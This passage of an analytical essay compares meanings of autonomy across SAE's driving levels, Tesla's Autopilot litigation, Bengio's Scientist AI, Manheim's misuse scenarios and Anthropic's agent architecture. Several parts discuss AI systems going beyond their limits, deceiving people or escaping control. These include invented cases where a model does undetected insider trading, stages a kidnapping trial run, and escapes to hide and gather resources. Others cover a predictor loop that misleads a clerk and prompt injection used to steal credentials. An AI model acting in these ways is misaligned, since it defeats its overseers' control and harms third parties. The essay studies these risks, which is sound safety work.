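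SAE persuaded people to adopt its levels of driving automation but not to give up the word "autonomous". Shuttleworth called J3016 the industry's most-cited reference for what automated vehicles can do, and courts and lawyers now use its categories. Eley, King and colleagues (2024), in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, credit it with giving engineers a common terminology and describe how later editions added human roles, fleet operations and remote assistance. The adoption of the levels probably matters more than the survival of the word, because a reader who knows that a car is Level 2 knows that its driver must watch the road, even if people call the car autonomous.

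### A statute that keeps the word

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, defines a vehicle as travelling "autonomously" when equipment rather than an individual controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. Autonomy here means independence from supervision, as it does in the Pentagon's directive.

This wording avoids some of SAE's complaints. "Autonomously" describes how a vehicle is travelling at a given time, so the same car can travel autonomously on the motorway but not in town. A Level 2 feature fails the test because the driver must monitor the road. A Level 3 feature seems to pass, since its user only has to respond when asked. The definition relies on "control", but the second condition removes much of the ambiguity because it depends on whether anyone is watching in order to step in.

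The Act does not resolve SAE's objection about outside help. A car that depends on a remote server for data could still count as travelling autonomously, provided no individual controls or monitors it. A regulator concerned about lost connections would have to ask about them separately.

Unlike J3016, the Act also attaches responsibilities to the word. A vehicle needs government authorisation as self-driving, so the manufacturer's intention is not enough, and an authorised company must ensure that the vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally. The Act also creates offences for marketing that could confuse people about whether a vehicle can travel autonomously. A California regulator accused Tesla of similar marketing.

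### Tesla's names before a regulator

Tesla sold driver-assistance features under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Autopilot helps a car accelerate, brake and stay in its lane, and the more expensive package adds lane changes and responses to traffic signals. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla's marketing from May 2021 also described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

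California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed its accusations in November 2023. Tesla replied that its disclosures told buyers to supervise the features. It also argued that "capability" in the product's name referred to what the cars would be able to do after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024).

An administrative law judge rejected these defences after a hearing in July 2025, and on 16 December the DMV adopted her findings that both names were misleading and violated state law. Electrek (2026) quotes the ruling as placing "Autopilot" in a "long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". Another Electrek (2026) article quotes it as calling "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false".

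The judge proposed to suspend Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. According to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025), Tesla could comply either by dropping the name or by confirming that its cars could operate without active monitoring by a human. The second option would have made the name accurate by changing the cars, and it depends on much the same fact as the British definition.

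California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla had already switched to the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". But four days before the announcement, it had sued to reverse the ruling. Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026) reported Tesla's argument that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that they did not make the car autonomous. The suit was still pending in late February.

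In this case the names were the violation. The DMV did not have to show that there had been a crash or even a complaint, and Tesla protested that "not one single customer" had come forward. The agency found that the cars could not operate as "autonomous vehicles", using a word that SAE rejects. Using it did no harm there, because a driver-assistance feature that needs constant supervision is not autonomous under any of the stricter definitions.

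Private buyers have found it harder to use the advertising in court. In October 2026 a federal appeals court decertified a class action by drivers who said Tesla had deceived them about full self-driving. There was no proof that all the class members had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers asked the full court to reconsider later that month. The decertification concerned whether the drivers could sue as a group, so it did not settle whether Tesla's product names were misleading.

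### Tesla's names before a jury

The Florida case arose from a crash on 25 April 2019, when George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62 mph, overriding the 45 mph limit that Autopilot applied on that road. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and struck a parked SUV, which hit Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was badly injured.

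The pre-trial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) records that the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but gave no audible warning of them and never engaged its emergency brakes. Both sides agreed that Autopilot was a Level 2 system, that a Level 2 driver is responsible for watching the road, and that McGee could have avoided or mitigated the crash by doing so.

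McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that detecting stop signs was his job, but he also thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. He got his ideas from information on the car and probably from online videos, one of which showed people driving with their hands off the wheel. The court found no evidence that he had seen a Tesla commercial in which the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

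Before the trial, the judge dismissed a claim of defective manufacture and one of negligent misrepresentation, which was the claim most directly about what Tesla had told people. Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, reports that the failure-to-warn claim survived partly because drivers might have trouble finding the risks in the touchscreen manual. The judge also held that McGee's careless driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. His expectation therefore mattered legally, whether or not it came from the name "Autopilot".

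The other surviving claim was defective design. One theory behind it, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, was that drivers could activate Autopilot on roads it was not designed to handle. The manual restricted Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane rural road. The system could operate outside its operational design domain, and a better name would not have prevented that.

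In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company, and that the judge upheld the award in February 2026. The agreed Level 2 classification did not protect Tesla, which is consistent with SAE's standard, since a level describes the driver's expected role and does not settle who pays for a crash.

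We can only infer how much the name "Autopilot" contributed to the 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that the plaintiffs' lawyers listed ways Tesla could have designed Autopilot differently, starting with its name, but it describes the major design theories as concerning matters such as which roads the feature would work on. It also points out that the victims were bystanders. In most states, a driver who sued after a similar split of the blame would have collected nothing. Electrek reports that Tesla has settled at least four more Autopilot cases since the verdict and takes this as a sign that the company feared other juries. That is plausible, but the settlements don't show which argument Tesla feared.

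If Tesla had given Autopilot a duller name, such as "lane and speed support", the plaintiffs could still have argued that Tesla let drivers use it on the wrong roads, but they would have had a weaker explanation for why McGee trusted it. If Tesla had kept the name but blocked the feature on rural roads, Autopilot would not have been on at that junction. The block still might not have saved Benavides Leon, because the plaintiffs' experts conceded that it would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and he could have reached for his phone in any car.

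The verdict is now before a federal appeals court. The plaintiffs argue that the jury had enough evidence to find both that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, had caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

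## Scientist AI and other proposals for systems that answer but do not act

Cars and weapons are useful only if something acts, but for many other tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or planning a route, a machine could supply an answer and leave the acting to people. Some researchers want to build very capable AI this way because they think it would be safer. Their approach will work only if they can make the part that thinks extremely powerful without creating a system that acts.

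### Tools and agents

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, the research group later renamed MIRI. One of his objections was that the institute neglected the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI, according to *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post about that objection. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another.

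The essayist Gwern quotes the argument at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky describes both kinds of system as two steps:

1. Calculate which action would maximise some quantity P, given the data.
2. Tool: explain the result to the user, including its likely effects and the runners-up. Agent: carry out the action.

The first step is the same in both, so a tool and an agent, in Karnofsky's sense, can have identical decision components. The invoice assistant would become a tool if its harness showed each payment request to a clerk, who then made the payment. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two steps in most or all modern software, and that a very capable AI in "tool mode" would be extremely useful and far safer. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone.

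That last claim depends on what the system maximises over. Google Maps, as Karnofsky describes it, picks the route with the best score, but does not choose the wording of its display by how many drivers it will persuade. If a designer trained the display to get more people onto the recommended route, the second step would select outputs for their effect on people, and users would have some reason to worry about trickery even though the software still took no actions. Removing the "execute" step is therefore not enough. Scientist AI is largely an attempt to prevent outputs from being selected for their effect on people.

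### Agency in three parts

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is the main advocate of Scientist AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that AI agents more capable than people might resist being switched off, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. They want to build a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it.

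They analyse agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree:

- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.
- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent she is.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that classifies images has no such preference if its training only fits it to the data, but it acquires one if its designer gives one of the answers double weight.

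Affordances are roughly the part of a system's reach that involves changing things. Goal-directedness is broader than setting one's own goals, because the chess program counts as goal-directed even though its designer supplied the goal.

Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. They restrict two for redundancy. The Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only "actions" would be to report probabilities. They hope its intelligence could then grow without limit. The analysis shows that the three properties are distinct, but whether anyone can train a system to have a great deal of one and almost none of the others depends on training methods.

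### A model of the world and a machine for questions

The design in the 2025 paper has two components. A world model proposes theories about what causes what, and weights each by its simplicity and by how well it explains the data:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

An inference machine, which is a neural network, then takes a question X and a possible answer Y and estimates how probable Y is. It does not rely on the single best theory but averages over all of them. If the question itself gives no clue about which theory is right:

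P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, theory) × P(theory | data), summed over all theories

Suppose a supplier emails the firm with new bank details, and the firm asks how likely it is that the next payment will go to a fraudster. On one theory, with a weight of 0.8, the supplier has changed banks, and the chance of fraud is 2%. On another, with a weight of 0.2, someone has broken into the supplier's email account, and the chance is 60%. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.136, or about 14%. A program that used only the likelier theory would report 2%, and a firm that holds back payments with a risk above 5% would send the money.

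Bengio and colleagues also expect the system to become safer as it gets more computing power, which is their main reason for thinking that intelligence can grow while the other two pillars stay low. Given the data and the starting assumptions, each well-posed question has exactly one correct probability. More computing power brings the network closer to that probability and leaves it less freedom to give a different answer. In a system that maximises reward, more computing power instead helps the system find ways to cheat. The network is guaranteed to reach the correct probability only in the limit of unlimited computing power, so a real network will always have some error. The guarantee also fails for questions that assume something impossible. The probability is then 0/0, as it was for Demski and Garrabrant's agent that was certain it would not take an action, and any answer satisfies the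 training objective.

The other design choice is to label every claim in the training text with its source, as Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Scientist AI*. Language models learn to continue what people have written, and people write to persuade, flatter and deceive. The Sun does not revolve around the Earth, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. If the internet filled up with text saying that the Earth is flat, ordinary training would make a model more likely to repeat the claim. Training on labelled claims would instead teach it something about the people who make the claim, and it would still have to judge from all the evidence whether the Earth is flat. In the same way, the system would treat a threat or a plan in the training text as evidence about its writer rather than a pattern to copy.

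### What LawZero has produced since

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop the idea. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero described a version with a "generator" that proposes hypotheses and arguments and an "estimator" that assigns them probabilities. Only the estimator has to be neutral, since a self-serving argument from the generator should do little harm if the estimator gives it a low probability. They said the work was under way and that they would test each component as they went.

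A formal safety argument followed in the summer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require training to be "consequence-invariant", which means that nothing in it may reward or select a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data. Developers may not even choose between saved versions by checking which did better after release. Under this and other assumptions they prove an inequality, which in simplified notation is:

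P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of error, where predictors are grouped before training by how far they are from the correct probabilities. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are only an illustration, because the paper argues that R and C are small but measures neither. It argues that R should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, such as judging each step of a harmful plan to be safe.

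The paper limits the result to hidden goals in the predictor itself. The result doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, malicious instructions hidden in a query, or the safety of agents built on the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, acknowledged most of these limits and added that LawZero is researching agentic extensions.

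The surrounding code would also use the predictor to check answers before releasing them. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing this number, the code uses the predictor to estimate the chance that releasing it would lead to harm, and the chance of the same harm if nothing is released. If the estimated chance of harm from release is 30%, which is far too high for a deadly toxin, the user receives a symbol that means "no prediction".

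In the 2026 documents, Scientist AI is still closer to a specification than to a finished system. The safety paper lists requirements for labelling claims but gives no complete algorithm for doing it. One experiment on LawZero's research page tested existing language models, not Scientist AI. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence and then asked it which one, and the models could often answer with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because a model that can detect signs of training might behave differently during training. In July 2026 the chip company Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) called essential for training and evaluating core components at scale.

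A more direct test would be to retrain an ordinary language model with the new objective and the labelled data, and see whether it becomes safer and more accurate. Bengio and colleagues suggest this in the safety paper, although they want the real system to be trained from scratch so that it inherits no human drives.

*AI Safety* (2026) proposes a smaller role for the predictor, as one supervisor within a larger system. When an agent proposes to install a software patch, for example, the predictor would forecast the consequences, while independent verification and operational controls would provide the remaining oversight. This seems the most realistic use of the idea, and it makes the predictor part of a system that acts.

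### Four functions, several suppliers

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas start from arrangements of that kind. In their account, an agent needs goals, situational awareness, planning capacity and implementation capacity, and different systems can supply these four functions. For example, someone making tea has to want it, know where the kettle is, work out that she should go downstairs, and have hands to fill the kettle.

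One of their examples is a company with publicly traded shares. The legal entity's goal is to maximise value for shareholders, and it takes formal actions such as appointing a chief executive. Its board does the planning, learns much of what it needs from employees, and may pay headhunters to find out more. The whole arrangement pursues profit quite effectively, even though the legal entity has no thoughts.

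In these terms, a Scientist AI would supply knowledge of the world and perhaps some planning, while people would set the goals and carry out the actions. Bengio and colleagues say that their system would have no situational awareness, meaning awareness of its own place in the world. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas use the phrase more broadly, to include knowing things like where the kettle is, which a Scientist AI would be very good at.

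They think planning without ulterior motives is possible in principle, because people can work out how a burglar would enter their house without wanting to burgle it. They are less sure that developers can train a strong general planner without it acquiring some goals. The functions are also harder to separate in a system that has to decide what to look at next, since what is worth knowing depends on the goal. Even if each function has a different supplier, the assembled system can still do whatever an agent with all four could do.

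### A few lines of code

Assembling such a system takes very little work. Suppose a developer has access to a predictor that only answers questions and remembers nothing between them:

```
history = what has happened so far
repeat until the goal is reached:
    for each available action a:
        score(a) = Predictor("the goal will be reached", given history and a)
    carry out the action with the highest score
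    add the result to history
```

The loop supplies the goal, memory and means of acting that the predictor lacks, and together they form an agent by Karnofsky's definition and by that of Bengio and colleagues. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's page for *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the same point with chess. A program trained only to classify moves by quality would become a player as soon as someone labelled its outputs "moves". As with the worn gear in the reinforcement learning example, nothing inside the component determines which description is right.

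Bengio and colleagues described this danger themselves in 2025, and warned that a user could create such an agent by accident. Their reply is that the goal and the actions would at least be in code that people can read, whereas the goals of an agent trained by reward may be hidden in its network. They would also add a check:

```
skip a if it raises Predictor("serious harm") too far above the level for doing nothing
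```

Readable code helps an auditor, but it doesn't make the loop behave honestly. Suppose the invoice assistant runs on this loop, and its goal is to get a payment past the clerk. The predictor gives a plain request a 90% chance of approval and a misleading one 97%. Both numbers are correct, and the loop sends the misleading request. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that building honesty into AI would be a way to get safety. In this case, every answer is honest, but the system still deceives the clerk. The 2025 paper similarly concedes that asking for plans could bring back the dangerous sub-goals of ordinary agents.

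The extra check would help if misleading the clerk counts as harm. But whoever writes the loop can also delete the check, so it protects people only if the developer wants it there. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore restrict access to the system and refuse questions about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD. Such a filter would also have to recognise the loop's questions, which don't mention an agent. They are only about whether one thing will happen if another does, and individually they look much like the questions a scientist would ask.

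The loop shows that a safe predictor doesn't make every system around it safe, and LawZero doesn't claim that it does. The loop isn't evidence against the narrower claim that the predictor has no goals of its own. If that claim is true, people can learn what the system is trying to do by reading the loop, which would be considerably better than guessing.

### Competition

Gwern argues that even a successful tool AI would lose out to agents. The economic half of the argument relies on Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest step of a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to decide, making the rest of the program infinitely fast only doubles its speed, while a rival without an overseer has no such limit. The human may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program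 play as a team, people once won games by choosing among the program's suggestions. By about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The other half of the argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run will learn faster than one that cannot make these choices. Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can always decline to act, in which case it does as well as a tool.

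The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it compares only performance. An agent that matches a tool on every test could still be much more dangerous. The argument about learning also uses "action" to mean both steps inside a computation and acts in the world. One of Gwern's main examples is attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to the relevant parts of its input. Attention happens entirely inside the computation, so a Scientist AI could use it as freely as any agent and still do nothing but return an answer.

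The Scientist AI does, however, lose some learning because it does not choose new data from the world. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, it averages over them and does not try to find out which is right. The 2025 paper proposes a partial remedy in which software suggests the experiments likely to be most informative and people carry them out. This would recover some of the lost learning, but it would bring back the delay of waiting for people.

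Bengio and colleagues have a better answer to the economic half. They argue that a guardrail works alongside agents, so it doesn't have to beat them in the market. A company might pay for one if it made an agent safe enough to use in medicine or banking. But they also say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, so the company would be running two powerful systems, which could be expensive. The check would also add some delay, though far less than a person would.

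Neither side expects the market alone to produce a safe outcome. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. Bengio and colleagues call for legislation and international treaties. The argument from competition is a convincing forecast of what companies will build if nobody stops them. But it is also a reason to regulate agents, so it is a weak objection to people who want both tools and regulation.

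### Answers that people act on

A system that only answers questions still affects the world when people act on its answers, and the more they trust those answers, the less they check them. Drivers follow Google Maps and Waze, and Los Angeles residents regularly accuse such apps of making traffic worse. Gwern calls the drivers appendages of the tool, and their position is similar to that of an analyst who approves whatever a targeting aid marks.

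Another difficulty is that a predictor's answer can help make itself true. Suppose someone asks it for the probability that a bank will fail this month, and savers will read the reply. A forecast of 5% would keep them calm, and the true chance would be 5%. A forecast of 90% would make them rush to withdraw their money, raising the true chance to 90%. A forecast of 30% would frighten some of them and raise the true chance to 50%, so it would be wrong. Both the 5% and 90% forecasts would be accurate, so a system that optimizes only for accuracy could give either.

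One remedy in the 2025 paper is to ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. Another, which LawZero developed in 2026, is to ask, for each possible answer, what the probability would be if the system published it. If the published number is 5%, 30% or 90%, the predicted probability is 5%, 50% or 90%, respectively. Each is an ordinary prediction with one correct value, so the predictor has no choice to make. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

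Even with accurate answers, the surrounding code has to pick a number to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that it could do so without regard to the consequences, for example by choosing the forecast that is least committal about the future. If that means the forecast closest to even odds, the code would publish 90% and ruin the bank. The safety paper allows the code to prefer the safer forecast under explicit rules that people can audit. That policy is better for the bank's savers, but the system as a whole then selects an output for its effect on the world, with the predictor's help, and somebody has to decide which effects count as safer.

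### Goals that training did not ask for

LawZero wants the predictor itself never to make such choices, but ordinary training could easily teach it to make them. A system rewarded for accuracy over many years could raise its score by making the world more predictable. LawZero compares this to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. Consequence-invariant training removes this incentive because the data are complete before the predictor gives its first answer, so no later result can improve its score.

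A system might still develop a goal without being rewarded for it. To predict people well, it has to work out how they plan, and the part that does this might start making plans of its own. Gwern thought this worry was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early large language model that learned only by predicting text, proved good at imitating agents. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, predicts that the design will have the same alignment failures as agents.

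One reply is that hidden goals are rare. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors are an exponentially small fraction of possible predictors. The 2025 paper adds that a theory containing a hidden agenda would need a longer description, and that ten extra bits cut its starting probability by a factor of 1,024.

The rarity of dangerous predictors among random ones is weak evidence that training will avoid them, because good predictors are also extraordinarily rare and training finds them. The safety paper accounts for this with C, the factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors. Training finds accurate predictors because it rewards accuracy at every step, and it never directly rewards danger. But C could still be large if dangerous predictors tended to have some other property that training does reward,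 such as an internal planner that predicts other planners efficiently. The paper calls such a link an accidental correlation and assumes that it is limited. This assumption is plausible but unproven, and only experiments on trained systems can show how large C is.

The people who run the project could also reintroduce selection. The 2026 rules allow the results of earlier predictions to enter the data for a later version as ordinary observations, but nobody may choose versions by their effects. A company that withdrew a predictor its customers disliked, and kept one they liked, would be making the kind of selection that the rules forbid the algorithm to make. The requirement has to apply to the company's managers as well as its software, because after enough rounds the remaining predictor might well be one that tells customers what they want to hear.

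### When the instructions are to blame

Even if LawZero succeeds and the predictor has no hidden goals, Manheim's argument suggests that a good deal of danger would remain. People often divide AI risks into misuse, where a person directs the harm, and "real" AI risk, where the system acts on its own. Manheim thinks autonomy is mostly a misleading way to separate the two, and gives four scenarios set in 2028.

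1. A financial firm tells a language model to trade with the funds it has been given. The model has access to much of the firm's data, and some of its most profitable strategies amount to insider trading. Nobody notices.
2. A criminal group asks a system for a plan to blackmail a government, and tells it to present the plan before carrying it out. To check that a kidnapping would work, the system arranges a trial run on a stranger. The group decides the plan is too risky and shuts the system down, without knowing that someone is locked in a room.
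3. A safety team asks a model to build an autonomous version of itself, as a test. It succeeds without the team noticing, escapes, and works out from public discussion that an autonomous AI is supposed to hide and gather resources.
4. The makers of a system tell it to be self-aware and choose its own goals. It goes into business, pays them large dividends and ends up controlling almost all the capital on earth.

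Manheim calls the first case closer to a badly specified goal than to autonomy, and the second an accident during misuse. The third looks like what people mean by full autonomy, but the team requested it. In the fourth, the system chooses its own goals without going against its makers' intentions, yet it counts as a self-directed agent if anything does. Every case stems from an instruction, so we can't tell whether the harm was misuse by asking whether the system acted autonomously.

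The second case fits this pattern less well than the others. The group told the system to report before acting, but it arranged an abduction before reporting. Manheim accepts that it went beyond what the group intended. The instructions arguably led to the harm, but the system did not simply follow them. The scenarios are also invented, so they show that such cases are possible but not how common they would be.

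They do show that an instruction can lead to harm that nobody chose, so we cannot determine who is at fault from the instruction alone. A system that is less of an agent is also not necessarily less dangerous. The trading model is the least autonomous of the four by most definitions, but a more capable version with the same access could do enormous damage.

Autonomy in the sense of independence from supervision still matters. In every scenario somebody failed to check. The firm reviewed its trades only occasionally, the kidnappers and the safety team did not know what their systems were doing, and the businessmen stopped receiving questions they could understand. Reach also matters, since the trading model could not have used private conversations without permission to read them. Self-set goals make a practical difference in the fourth case, even though the makers asked for them, because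 an inspector who read the original instruction would learn that the system chooses its own goals but not what it will choose next.

All four scenarios could occur even if the predictor had no hidden goals. An honest predictor run in a loop could produce the insider trading if the goal was to make profitable trades and nothing checked whether they were legal. The firm could also have used the same predictor to prevent it, by asking whether each trade broke the law and blocking trades based on the answer.

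## Model and system in language-model agents and in the EU AI Act

An honest predictor became an agent once a few lines of code called it in a loop. Companies now sell much larger versions of that loop, with a language model in place of the predictor. The engineers who build these systems and the lawmakers who regulate them group the parts differently.

### One task through Managed Agents

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) describes the design of Managed Agents, a service that runs long tasks for customers on Anthropic's computers. The design divides an agent into three parts. The "brain" is the language model Claude together with its harness. The "hands" are the tools and the sandboxes, which are sealed environments where Claude can run code and edit files. The "session" is a log of everything that has happened, which the software can add to but not rewrite.

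Suppose a customer asks the service to fix a bug in a program and then update the ticket that reported it. The work might go like this:

1. The harness records the request in the session and passes it to Claude. No sandbox exists yet.
2. Claude asks to run the program's tests. The harness sets up a sandbox with a copy of the code and sends it the command.
3. The sandbox returns the results as text. The harness logs them and passes them to Claude, which selects an edit.
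4. The sandbox crashes. The harness reports this to Claude as a failed tool call, and Claude asks to try again in a new one.
5. The harness crashes. A new copy starts, reads the session and continues from the last entry.
6. The tests pass, and Claude asks to update the ticket. A separate program, called a proxy, logs in to the ticketing system and makes the change.

The brain uses the same kind of call for every tool:

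execute(name, input) → string

The harness sends the name of a tool and some input, and gets text back. This works the same way whether the tool is a sandbox, a phone or a game emulator. A few other calls create sandboxes, add entries to the log and restart a harness from it. Anthropic compares these calls to the command computers use to read a file, which works the same way on a 1970s disk and a modern drive. Each part relies only on these calls, so engineers can replace one part without affecting the others. One brain can also use several sandboxes, or pass one to another brain.

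### Why the first version failed

In Anthropic's first version, the harness, the session and the sandbox ran in one container, a package of software with its own files. This was easy to build, but if the container failed, the session was lost. Faults were also hard to trace, because a bug in the harness, a lost network message and a failed container looked the same from outside. To find out more, an engineer had to go into the container, which often held the customer's data.

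The design also relied on everything Claude worked on being in the container, so customers who wanted Claude to work inside their private networks had to either connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

Security was another problem, because the same container held the credentials for the customer's accounts and ran code that Claude had just written. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that a model will read. If Claude followed such instructions and searched its own container, the attacker could obtain the credentials and use them to start new sessions without restrictions.

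Anthropic decided to keep credentials where the generated code cannot reach them, rather than rely on credentials that permit very little. It argued that limiting a credential relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with it, and that this assumption becomes less safe as Claude improves. For most tools, a proxy fetches the credential from a vault when Claude makes a call. For code repositories, the service sets up access when it creates the sandbox, so Claude can upload changes without handling the credential.

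This protects the credentials from theft but does much less to prevent misuse. Planted instructions could still lead Claude to upload harmful code, because the session has permission to upload. The invoice assistant could likewise pay a fraudster through a proxy without seeing the bank password.

The new design was also faster. Previously every session had to wait for a container to start, even if it never ran any code. Anthropic reports that the median time to the first piece of Claude's response fell by about 60%, and that the 95th percentile, the wait that only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by over 90%. These figures come from the company's own testing, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), published in June. Neither post gives the waits in seconds or describes what the sessions were doing. The figures measure the time to the start of a response,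 not the time to finish a task, so a customer whose task needs a sandbox from the start may notice less improvement.

Anthropic therefore made the split mostly for reliability, speed and security, and none of these reasons requires a view on which part is the agent. It also uses the word "agent" in different ways. In the June post, an "agent" is a configuration of a model, a prompt, tools and guardrails, and the sandbox belongs to a separate "environment". Tools are therefore part of the agent in that post, although the April post treated them as part of the hands. This is unlikely to confuse engineers, because the April division is between running programs and the June one is between settings that a customer fills in. A contract that made somebody responsible for "the agent" would need to specify which meaning applied.

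Anthropic has a practical reason to group the harness with the model, since engineers adapt one to the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could take in, so engineers added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this when they ran it with the same harness, and the resets served no purpose.

### One model, two scores

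Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness can affect a model's score. The test is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games, and the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. In September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same set of games.

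The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It gives the model all the information needed to solve each game, but between moves the model keeps only whatever notes it writes. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses two features that OpenAI designed for its models. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and the other, compaction, replaces a long record with a summary.

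The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it responds. ARC Prize's full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

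At the same effort level, the gap between the Standard harness and the adapter ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 points at "low". Changing the effort level moves the score by 45 points on the Standard harness but barely affects it with the adapter. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an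 interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own later runs with Astra were consistent with its result.

### What the gap shows

The scores show that testing a model with one harness can badly understate what it will do with another. Astra had the same trained parameters and the same possible moves in each game under both harnesses, so its reach did not change. The harnesses differed in how much of Astra's earlier play and reasoning they made available when it chose its next move. That is a good argument for counting at least part of the harness as part of the decision component.

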